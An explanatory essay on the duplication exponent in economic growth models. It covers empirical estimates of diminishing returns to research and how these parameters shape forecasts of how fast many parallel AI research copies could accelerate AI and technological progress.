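# Diminishing returns from more researchers, and what economists' models imply for AI copies

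## How growth models represent the duplication of research

Economists who study long-run growth model the link between research effort and technological progress with an equation called an idea production function. One exponent in it, λ (lambda), sets how much a field gains when more people work on it at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers discover twice as much in a year. If λ is lower, they discover less than that because they repeat or crowd each other's work. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the exponent to AI systems, since a laboratory with one system capable of research can run many copies of it at once. In the growth equation, λ determines whether a laboratory running 1,000 copies of its best researcher would progress 1,000 times faster.

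The reasoning starts with a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. Only one person at a time can drive a given car, but any number of factories can use one chip design without anyone having to invent it again. The economist Charles Jones has built much of his work on this property. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, quotes William Petty's 1682 remark that an ingenious person is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Because ideas are nonrival, the rest of the 4 million can all use what that person finds. For the same reason, finding it a second time adds almost nothing beyond, at best, a check on the first person's work, whereas a second car can carry more passengers.

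### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

In 1990 Paul Romer published a full growth model centred on nonrival ideas. In that model and others published soon afterwards, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year with 100,000 researchers, it improves by 4 per cent a year with 200,000, for as long as they keep working. On this assumption, 1,000 copies of an AI researcher would produce 1,000 times as much growth as one.

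Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested the proportionality in Romer's equation with data from four rich countries. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950, and almost one million about four decades later. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987. Romer's equation implies that a fivefold rise in researchers produces a fivefold rise in productivity growth. Jones used total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth instead showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany, and fell in France and Japan.

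Because ideas cross borders, a single country may be the wrong unit to test. Jones answered that research staff rose in all four countries, so any weighted sum of them also rises, and adding more countries would be unlikely to reverse that. The proportionality could still hold if some unexplained decline in productivity happened to cancel the growth in research every year. Jones thought this explanation was ad hoc, which seems right.

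### The revised equation

Jones kept most of Romer's model and changed the equation for new ideas. In its general form it reads:

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and S is the number of researchers at that time. The constant δ (delta) is the overall productivity of research, and λ is the duplication exponent. The idea difficulty exponent, β (beta), sets how fast research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, falls as technology advances. Jones writes the exponent on A as φ (phi), so β = 1 − φ. Romer assumes that λ = 1 and β = 0.

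Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = δ S^λ / A^β

If β is 1, a fixed team finds the same number of new ideas every year, say two. Those two ideas are growth of 2 per cent when the world knows 100 ideas, but only 1 per cent when it knows 200. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help the team find more new ideas each year, but the percentage growth rate still falls. If β is above 1, the team finds fewer new ideas each year because the easy ones have already been found.

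Now let the number of researchers grow at a steady rate n. The growth rate of technology can hold steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top, S^λ, grows at λn. The bottom, A^β, grows at βg. Setting them equal gives

g = λn/β

If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Steady progress therefore requires the number of researchers to keep growing, roughly as it has in the United States. Researchers cannot outnumber the population, however, so in the very long run n cannot exceed population growth. The fuller model appeared in August 1995 as *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones says its main consequence is that research still generates growth, but the long-run rate depends on things like population growth that economists usually take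 as given.

A single increase in research, however large, raises growth only temporarily. With the same exponents (λ = 0.5, β = 1) and initial growth of 2 per cent a year, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 and then holding it fixed raises growth to an annual rate of about 63 per cent. The rate falls to 39 per cent after one year and 15 per cent after five, because every advance makes the next percentage point harder to get. Growth is back to 2 per cent after about 48 years, when technology is 32 times its starting level, which is 1,000 raised to the power λ/β. The ratio λ/β, or returns ratio, is the percentage gain in technology that eventually follows from one per cent more research.

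### Crowding now and difficulty later

The exponents β and λ both produce diminishing returns and are easy to confuse. Jones compares the difficulty of finding ideas, which β represents, to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch can make the next one harder. The same pond can illustrate λ, which represents the duplication of research. If fifty anglers fish at the same time, they tangle their lines and cast at the same fish, so they catch fewer than fifty times what one angler would. If forty-nine of them leave, the crowding ends at once, but the pond still has fewer fish.

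The evidence against Romer's assumption is evidence that ideas get harder to find as more are discovered. If β were 0 and crowding were the only problem, a fivefold rise in researchers would have multiplied growth by 2.2 with λ at 0.5, and raised it by 38 per cent with λ at 0.2. Growth instead stayed flat, which requires a β above 0 or a λ so low that extra researchers are nearly useless. The corrected equation in Jones's May 1995 paper has no λ and raises only A to a power.

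The case for λ below 1 came separately and rested on plausibility. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) lets λ take any value above 0 and up to 1, because doubling the number of people looking for ideas at one time may less than double the number of distinct discoveries. Economists can't infer λ from a steady growth rate either, because λ affects that rate only through the ratio λ/β. An economy with λ at 1 and β at 2 has the same long-run growth rate as one with λ at 0.5 and β at 1. But if the number of researchers rose 1,000-fold overnight, the pace of discovery would rise 1,000-fold in the first economy and about 32-fold in the second.

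### Where duplication comes from

The simplest cause of duplication is that two people have the same idea. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* begins with famous cases, such as Newton and Leibniz with calculus, Darwin and Wallace with natural selection, and Bell and Gray filing for the telephone at almost the same time. These cases show that independent discovery happens but not how often, so Clancy turns to studies that count it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 per cent said this had happened with their current project. Assuming that current projects are half finished on average, Clancy estimates the risk at about 2.5 per cent per project. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein model they finish in a shared database, often before publication, and independent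 teams had worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins there. The rate is far lower among American patents, with 1,329 formal disputes over who invented first against some 6.3 million patents.

These numbers are small and, taken literally, imply a λ close to 1, but there are two problems with that reading. First, Clancy finds that collisions are more common for ideas that people can tell in advance will be big, so the overlap in valuable work is probably larger than the overlap in projects. Second, collision rates depend on the number of researchers. In a growth model by Gabrovski, firms choose their projects without coordinating, and the number of firms that choose any one idea follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent chance events. Under that distribution, if 3 per cent of discovered ideas have more than one discoverer, there are about 0.06 firms for every available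 idea. Doubling the number of firms then multiplies distinct discoveries by 1.94, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.96. If the number of firms instead grows 1,000-fold while the available ideas stay the same, about sixty firms choose each idea. Distinct discoveries then rise only 17-fold, whereas a constant λ of 0.96 would have predicted a 760-fold rise.

Assuming a fixed list of ideas is pessimistic, since discoveries open new questions and researchers do look at what their rivals are doing. But it does suggest that a constant λ is a simplification, and that it is safer for a doubling of the number of researchers than for a thousandfold increase.

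Other duplication is deliberate, as when firms race for a patent knowing that their rivals are running much the same programme. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, group these races with accidental overlap as "stepping on toes". Some of this duplication is useful. If one attempt at a problem has a 50 per cent chance of success, two independent attempts have a 75 per cent chance between them, so the second adds 25 percentage points, half as much as the first, and a third would add 12.5. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a probability model to argue that uncertainty justifies some duplication but that competition can still produce too much, because a firm deciding whether to enter the race considers its own chance of winning and not how little it adds to the chance that someone succeeds.

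Returns can also fall if laboratories hire the ablest people first. Each expansion then brings in weaker researchers, and output per head drops even when no two of them work on the same problem. This loss belongs in S, the research input. Jones weights researchers by their education for that sort of reason, though schooling is a rough proxy for talent. An economist who only counts heads will mistake falling ability for a low λ. Exact copies of one researcher are equally able, so a λ that includes this effect is too low for them.

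### A thousand copies, or one faster researcher

At a fixed level of technology, multiplying the number of researchers by M multiplies the pace of discovery by M^λ. The table shows the result for 2, 10 and 1,000 times as many researchers.

| λ | 2 × researchers | 10 × researchers | 1,000 × researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4 |

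When the number of researchers doubles, the difference between a λ of 0.75 and one of 0.5 is too small to detect reliably in noisy real-world data. With 1,000 copies, research goes 178 times as fast as with one copy if λ is 0.75, and 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5. If λ is 0.2, the thousand copies do the work of four researchers who never duplicate each other's efforts. These multiples describe the initial pace, before β starts to slow research.

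Jones defines λ in terms of the number of researchers working at one moment. Serial speed, meaning how fast a researcher gets through steps that must follow one another, is a different quantity. If every step in a laboratory ran ten times faster, experiments included, the laboratory would get through ten years of its ordinary history in one calendar year. The same people would make the same discoveries in the same order, with the same overlap in their work, so the pace would rise tenfold whatever the value of λ. In the equation, this speed-up multiplies δ by ten and leaves S unchanged. Ten copies of each researcher working at ordinary speed would instead multiply S by ten, and at a λ of 0.5 the pace would rise about 3.2 times.

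If half of a project's time goes to experiments that take as long as before, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster, and ten copies would be the better choice.

A model that counts faster thinking as extra researchers applies the same duplication penalty to speed as to copies. Suppose a laboratory has 100 copies of an AI researcher, and everything in it, including experiments, runs at ten times human speed. If the model counts them as 1,000 researchers and λ is 0.5, they make discoveries about 32 times as fast as a single human. If λ applies only to the number of copies, the 100 copies contribute a factor of ten and their speed contributes another factor of ten, so they make discoveries 100 times as fast.

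## What studies of human research have measured

Economists have measured the long decline in research productivity in many industries, but they know much less about λ. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb wrote the best-known study of the decline, and they assumed a value for λ instead of estimating one.

### The fall in research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If these men earn an average of $100,000, a laboratory that spends $200 million has 2,000 effective researchers, whatever mix of staff and equipment it buys. If its spending and the average income both double, the number is still 2,000.

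For the United States, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in total factor productivity and estimates the effective number of researchers from national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D) but includes software, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by somewhat less than half. Productivity growth per effective researcher therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research every 13 years to keep productivity growth constant.

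This extends Jones's 1995 argument and faces an objection that several economists raised in the late 1990s. A growing economy makes more kinds of products. If the number of products rises as fast as the number of researchers, the number of researchers per product stays the same, and research productivity could be constant for every product even as it falls in the national total. Bloom and his co-authors therefore looked at individual technologies and firms.

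Bloom, Jones and colleagues' main example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers at some 40 chip firms and equipment makers rose 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year. The growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The published version of the study (2020) kept this figure, but it depends on whose spending counts. In the 2017 working paper, the fall is 8-fold on a narrow measure, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broad measure.

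The results for crops vary more. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while its productivity fell 52-fold. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, research productivity fell 12-fold for corn and rose slightly for cotton. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial increased until the mid-1980s and then dropped steeply, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

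Among 469 American listed firms that the economists could follow across three decades, effective research rose by a factor of 3.8 and sales growth per researcher fell by a factor of 9.2. Sales are a rough measure of ideas, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When the economists included those firms and set their growth to 1 per cent a year, research productivity still fell by about 10 per cent a year.

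### Why the study sets λ at 1

All of these figures assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that their measure already accounts for talent. Less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to spending and less to the effective number of researchers. The measure therefore adjusts for falling ability but not for duplication, because two equally paid scientists who make the same discovery both count in full.

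They also argue that λ may differ in the short run and the long run. Doubling research within a year could cause a lot of duplication, whereas researchers who arrive over several decades have time to spread into new topics. This is reasonable for the history they study, but by the same reasoning a λ of 1 would be too high for a sudden expansion.

Economists have not agreed on another value either. Michael Kremer has considered a λ above 1, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Joseph Zeira has shown that firms can duplicate research in patent races even when λ is 1.

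Their most persuasive argument is that the choice of λ doesn't change the main finding. If growth is steady while the number of researchers rises, S^λ also rises for any λ above 0, so growth per unit of S^λ has to fall. A lower λ only slows the fall. When the economists repeated their calculations with λ at 0.75, the decline for the whole economy was 4.1 per cent a year instead of 5.3. The table gives some of their results, along with the β they calculate when λ is 1.

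| Technology | Period | Annual change in research productivity, λ = 1 | Annual change, λ = 0.75 | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −4.1% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | −5.1% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | −7.9% | 7.2 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | +1.6% | −0.9 |
| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | −11.1% | −9.4% | 1.1 |

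A finding that holds for every positive λ is robust, but for the same reason it can't show which λ is right.

### Why trends determine only the ratio

Rearranging the equation for steady growth gives the returns ratio as the growth rate of technology, g, divided by the growth rate of research, n:

λ/β = g/n

For chips, g is 35 per cent and n is 6.8 per cent, so λ/β is about 5. That makes β 0.19 if λ is 1, or 0.15 if λ is 0.75. A longer run of the same trend would not help to choose between the two pairs.

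For the whole economy the ratio is about 0.3, because technology grew by about 1.5 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year. One per cent more research therefore eventually yields about 5 per cent more transistors per chip but 0.3 per cent more total factor productivity.

Chips have a low β even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's, because β measures the fall per unit of progress, and chips progressed enormously. Demand for computing was strong enough for firms to keep adding researchers, which quickly advanced the technology and used up the easier ideas.

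Even the ratio λ/β is uncertain, because it depends on whose research is counted. With the narrow measure of chip research, n is 4.8 per cent and λ/β is 7.3. With the broad measure, n is 7.6 per cent and λ/β is 4.6.

Economists need a sudden change in research to separate the exponents λ and β. If chip firms had doubled their research overnight, growth would have jumped from 35 to 70 per cent a year with a λ of 1, but only to 59 per cent with a λ of 0.75, before β had time to affect it. Real research budgets seldom change that suddenly, and results can take years to arrive. Firms also tend to spend more when they expect a field to be fruitful, so some of any increase in discoveries that follows comes from the good prospects and would have happened with less money.

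### Attempts to estimate λ

Jones and Williams got around the problem by comparing the return on a little more research with the average return on all of it. λ is the first divided by the second. When λ is 1, an extra unit of research adds as much as the average unit, and when λ is 0.5, it adds half as much.

The average return comes from national totals. American industry spent about 2.2 per cent of private output on R&D between 1957 and 1997, and total factor productivity grew by 1.25 per cent a year. Each percentage point of output that went to research therefore came with about 0.57 percentage points of growth. For the extra return, Jones and Williams used studies that compare industries with different research budgets. They took 30 per cent as a cautious figure, which means that an industry spending one more percentage point of its output on research grows 0.30 percentage points faster.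 Dividing 0.30 by 0.57 gives 0.53. In a single line:

λ = 0.30 × 0.022 / 0.0125 ≈ 0.53

This estimate of λ is meant as a lower bound because it uses low values for both the return and the research share. Including government research raises the share to 3.1 per cent and λ to 0.74. Official statistics also miss a lot of activity that economists would call research, and counting it would raise λ further.

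The bound is uncertain. An industry with rich scientific opportunities will probably both spend more on research and grow faster, which makes the estimated return on spending too high. If the true return were 20 per cent, λ would be 0.35. The calculation also assumes that research causes all productivity growth. If research caused only half of it, the average return would halve and λ would be slightly above 1. Jones and Williams said they were not confident enough to pick exact values, and they ran their model with values of λ between 0 and 1.

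They also mention an estimate of about 0.2, which Samuel Kortum published in 1992, and give two reasons to distrust it. Kortum's model differs from theirs, so his parameter may not be the same quantity. He also used patents to measure discovery, and the number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century, while research grew greatly. Taken at face value, the patent counts imply that extra researchers achieved very little, but inventors may have patented a smaller share of what they found.

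Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of which features of a study go with higher or lower results. The average was again around 0.2. At that value, doubling research raises the pace of discovery by 15 per cent, compared with 44 per cent at Jones and Williams's 0.53.

The average of 0.2 may be too high or too low. Sequeira and Neves found signs of publication bias. Journals often prefer estimates that differ clearly from zero, and if that preference caused the bias, the true average could be even lower than 0.2. But their other findings suggest that 0.2 is too low. Estimates tend to be higher when a study measures research by labour, includes links between countries, or uses instrumental variables, a technique that looks for changes in research that have an outside cause.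 They tend to be lower when the sample has only rich countries.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap probably comes from how each study measures research. If a government doubles its research budget and the supply of scientists is limited, some of the money goes into higher salaries and the number of researchers less than doubles. Discoveries therefore respond more weakly to money than to people. This would fit the higher estimates that Sequeira and Neves found for labour. Random errors in the research data also pull an ordinary estimate towards zero, and instrumental variables can correct for that.

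The larger problem may be that estimates of λ include some of the effect of β. If a study ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas, its estimate of λ from the American trends would be close to zero. Careful studies control for the level of technology, but nobody can observe that level directly, and a poor measure removes only part of the bias. The estimates in the meta-analysis change with the measure of existing knowledge, which suggests that this problem affects them. I expect this bias makes the pooled average too low, though nobody has shown by how much.

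Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used confidential census records to follow patenting by American firms from 1977. When a firm raised its R&D spending by 1 per cent, its patents rose by 0.26 per cent at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent by 2016. These numbers resemble estimates of λ, but they describe a single firm, whereas λ describes the whole field. λ could be higher than the firm's figure if the firm runs short of good projects while the field still has plenty for newcomers. It could be lower if the firm wins patents that a rival would otherwise have won a few months later, because the firm's count then rises without any gain to the field.

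### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Fort and colleagues designed their study to test a different claim, that research productivity is falling because ideas are becoming scarcer. Bloom and his co-authors relate research directly to growth, but Fort's team examines two steps, from research to patents and from patents to growth, to find where the decline occurs.

They did not find it in the first step. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D fell among listed firms but rose among American firms as a whole. Two measures meant to capture quality rose per dollar in both groups. One counts citations from other firms, and the other counts "breakthrough" patents, whose text resembles later patents much more than earlier ones. The economists also tested whether firms patented less over time at a given level of research, and found a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of the test.

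The second step had not weakened either. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker over five years. By 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7. But the growth that firms shared regardless of their own patents fell from the 1990s onwards. Regulation, weaker competition or a slower spread of ideas between firms could have caused this fall, and the study does not determine which did.

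Some of this disagreement is about what an idea is. Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements, so a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. They admit that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A patent count instead tallies individual ideas. With β between 0 and 1, a team finds more new ideas each year even as the percentage growth it produces falls, so patents per researcher can rise while research productivity declines.

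A β of 3.4, the figure for the whole economy, does not necessarily rule out this reconciliation. The team should find fewer ideas each year if β is above 1, but the 3.4 is for productivity, which need not rise one for one with the stock of ideas. The online essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* illustrates the problem with a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. The engine may be losing power, or the car may be going uphill. Similarly, endless combinations of λ, β and a third exponent, for how much output rises with ideas, fit the trends. Bloom and his co-authors set λ and the third exponent to 1 and attribute the entire decline to β.

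The third exponent makes a large difference. In one typical run of the model by Jones and Williams, 1 per cent more ideas raises productivity by about 0.2 per cent, so a β of 3.4 for productivity becomes a β of about 0.7 for ideas. Patents per researcher could then rise while growth per researcher falls, assuming that one patent is worth about as much as another.

There are good replies to the challenge. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attribute the productivity slowdown to falling research productivity, since R&D spending rose across firms and industries while growth slowed. This is evidence against the idea that firms stopped trying to innovate, but it doesn't show whether they found fewer ideas or gained less from them. The chip evidence is stronger because transistors per chip are a physical quantity that can be counted without using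 patents or sales. Weak competition elsewhere in the economy cannot explain why the same rate of improvement needed 18 times as much research.

I think the challenge partly succeeds for the wider economy. Productivity data alone cannot show that scarcer ideas caused the whole decline, and Bloom and his co-authors concede that firms may have shifted towards research that merely defends their market position. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They found that a firm's returns to research rose sharply, but that new technology also became obsolete faster as rivalry increased. A firm can then earn more from research while the economy gains less, because part of the firm's gain is a rival's loss. If this rivalry intensified as research expanded, some of the decline that Bloom and his co-authors attribute to β came from researchers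 getting in each other's way.

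## How the estimates enter models of automated AI research

In Jones's equation, the number of researchers comes from outside the model and depends on the size of the population and how many people choose research as a career. But once AI systems can do the whole job of a human AI researcher, every improvement in AI software adds to the workforce looking for the next one, because it lets the same computers run more of these systems.

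### When progress accelerates

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of computing power, Z, and A is the number of AI researchers it can run on one unit of that power. It then has

S = A·Z

researchers. If the laboratory halves the computation each AI needs, A doubles and twice as many copies fit on the same chips. Putting A·Z in place of S in the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ (A·Z)^λ A^(1−β)

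and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ Z^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of technology now has two effects. It doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, growth gets faster with every doubling, even without more chips or new hires. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. If λ is less than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

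The condition λ > β is the same as a returns ratio, λ/β, above 1, which forecasters can determine from trend data. Progress would slow down with the ratio of 0.3 that Bloom and his co-authors' figures imply for the whole economy, and accelerate with their figure of 5 for computer chips. The relevant ratio here is the one for AI software.

### What λ still decides

Two laboratories with the same ratio can progress very differently. Suppose human researchers in both have been doubling the level of technology every year, and AI copies then increase the number of researchers 1,000-fold overnight.

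| | λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 | λ = 1, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Initial speed-up | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Time to the first doubling | 11 days | 8 hours |
| Each later doubling, compared with the one before | 93% as long | 87% as long |
| Time until the equation gives infinite technology | 5.5 months | 2.6 days |

No real technology becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out must stop the process. But managers at the first laboratory would have months to react, compared with a weekend at the second.

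A high λ can matter more than passing the threshold. If λ is 1 and β is 1.25, the ratio is 0.8 and progress slows from the start. The thousandfold increase in researchers from AI copies would still double the technology ten times in about ten days. In that time, the "explosive" laboratory, with λ at 0.5, would not have finished its first doubling.

### Estimates from AI software

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish them in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes 75 per cent as long as the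 one before, and software efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. If the second doubling instead takes six papers, it lasts three months, so progress is slowing.

In this example, two AIs write exactly twice as many papers as one, so λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, they would write only 1.4 papers a month and take 2.1 months to write the three papers, so progress would slow down rather than explode.

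To estimate the real ratio, Eth and Davidson ask how many times software has doubled for each doubling of the total research done on it. On a steady trend, this number equals λ/β. They rely mostly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of human researchers in a field. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The ratio already includes the effect of any duplication among these researchers, so no separate correction is needed.

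Eth and Davidson then adjust the ratio by judgment. They first raise it to between 1 and 4, because the efficiency figures miss new capabilities and improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew throughout the period covered by the data, and some of the improvement in software may have come from the extra experiments this allowed. The threshold for an explosion is 1, so the first range lies at or above it, while the second extends below it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much those experiments mattered.

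Their main text gives no value for λ, and their graph of possible futures leaves out duplication, which amounts to assuming λ is 1. If the ratio is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If λ were 0.5 instead, they would take 24, 19 and 15 days.

Davidson and Houlden include duplication in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They split research input into researchers' thinking and the computing power for experiments, which they hold fixed. A further exponent, α, sets the weight of thinking relative to experiments. Multiplying thinking by M therefore multiplies the pace of progress by M^(λα), and the returns ratio becomes λα/β.

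They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times as fast, which they count as 900 times as much thinking. They expect this to speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The median corresponds to a λα of about 0.3, and the range to values from 0.1 to 0.5. A λα of 0.3 could mean that λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, or that λ is 1, meaning no duplication, and α is 0.3.

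For the duplication effect, Davidson and Houlden cite the meta-regression on human research, but their median does not follow from its average λ of 0.2. At that value, 900 times as much thinking would speed up research at most 3.9 times, even if experiments were no obstacle. They base their higher figure largely on the expectations of AI researchers. Five researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to 10 for software alone by assuming that software accounts for half of all progress. So λ in this model is an assumption supported by expert guesses, and nobody measured it on AI copies.

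Counting speed as extra researchers also makes the estimate more cautious. If λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the workforce makes progress about 8 times as fast when duplication affects both the 30 copies and their thirtyfold speed, but about 15 times as fast when it affects only the copies.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the returns ratio ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls towards zero as software approaches a physical limit. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that progress at first keeps accelerating, and about the same chance that the explosion fits more than three years of recent AI progress into one year. The chance that it fits in more than ten years of progress is about 20 per cent. They list diminishing returns to parallel labour as the least important of their four main inputs, but this ranking holds only because users enter the initial speed-up separately.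 If the model calculated the speed-up from the exponent λα, raising λα from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the speed-up from 2-fold to 30-fold.

### Applying the equation to all of science

Other forecasters apply the exponents to technology in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They take a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 from Bloom and his co-authors, who studied human research and chose that λ as a test value rather than estimating it. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard it as conservative for AI, partly because additional AI researchers need not be less able than the first ones.

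These exponents give a returns ratio of about 0.3, so technology in this model cannot sustain its own acceleration. The growth comes from a separate forecast of AI research effort. In the conservative scenario, this effort starts equal to that of all human researchers and grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would be about 50 times as advanced after those ten years, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

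The result is sensitive to λ even when the returns ratio stays the same. Lowering λ to 0.5, and β in proportion, reduces the progress made in the decade to roughly 200 years' worth. With λ at 0.2, the average in the meta-regression, it falls to about 60 years' worth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which λ itself falls as the workforce grows. A growing population of AI researchers would presumably start with the work that is easiest to divide. Eventually most of what remains would be experiments that must follow one another, and more researchers would have little to do. They represent this by making growth proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers:

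g = θ ln(S)

Here θ (theta) is a constant and there is no β, so ideas never get harder to find. The units of S are chosen so that 1 per cent more researchers initially raises growth by 0.75 per cent, as in the main model. Every doubling of the workforce then adds 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. A ten-million-fold increase takes growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times the starting rate. With a constant λ of 0.75, the same increase would initially multiply growth by 178,000.

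The two versions give almost the same effect for a few per cent more researchers, the kind of change that studies of human research can observe, but their estimates for the AI workforce differ more than ten-thousandfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear in the logarithmic version, especially if ideas also get harder to find. The economist Phil Trammell, who suggested the logarithmic version, has also proposed a ceiling on parallel research.

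All of these calculations treat software or technology as a single stock. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead divides research into sectors that help each other. Better software can speed up chip design, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

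In a simplified case with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.6, software progress slows down when computing power is fixed. If each doubling of software also brings 23 per cent more computing power, through better chips and higher revenue, research input grows by a factor of 2.46, or 1.3 doublings. The threshold for acceleration then changes from λ > β to 1.3λ > β, and since 0.65 is greater than 0.6, progress accelerates.

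In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the equations, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress. Those trends do not determine λ, so the duplication penalty behind the six-year figure has to be assumed or taken from human research.

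### Weak researchers and strong ones

To convert better software into more copies, Eth and Davidson count a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as a doubling of efficiency would. If λ is 0.5 and a slightly better model doubles the pace of research, the improvement is equivalent to having four times as many copies of the old model. This conversion seems reasonable for small improvements, but it assumes that enough copies of a poor researcher can replace an excellent one.

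Tadepalli (2026), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all.

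Technology then improves AI in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. The tasks complement each other, so a large surplus of one is a poor substitute for another. An explosion requires both of these conditions:

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

When technology rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ (mu) per cent. The parameter σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can substitute for another. It is at least 0, which means not at all, and less than 1. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is again λ > β.

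If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, and AI able to do 90 per cent of the tasks, even unlimited computing power cannot raise output above about 370 times what the human staff would produce by themselves. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same computing power over more tasks without gaining any AI labour. However, an explosion does not require full automation. The human share of tasks never reaches zero in this model, and it only has to shrink fast enough for an explosion to occur.

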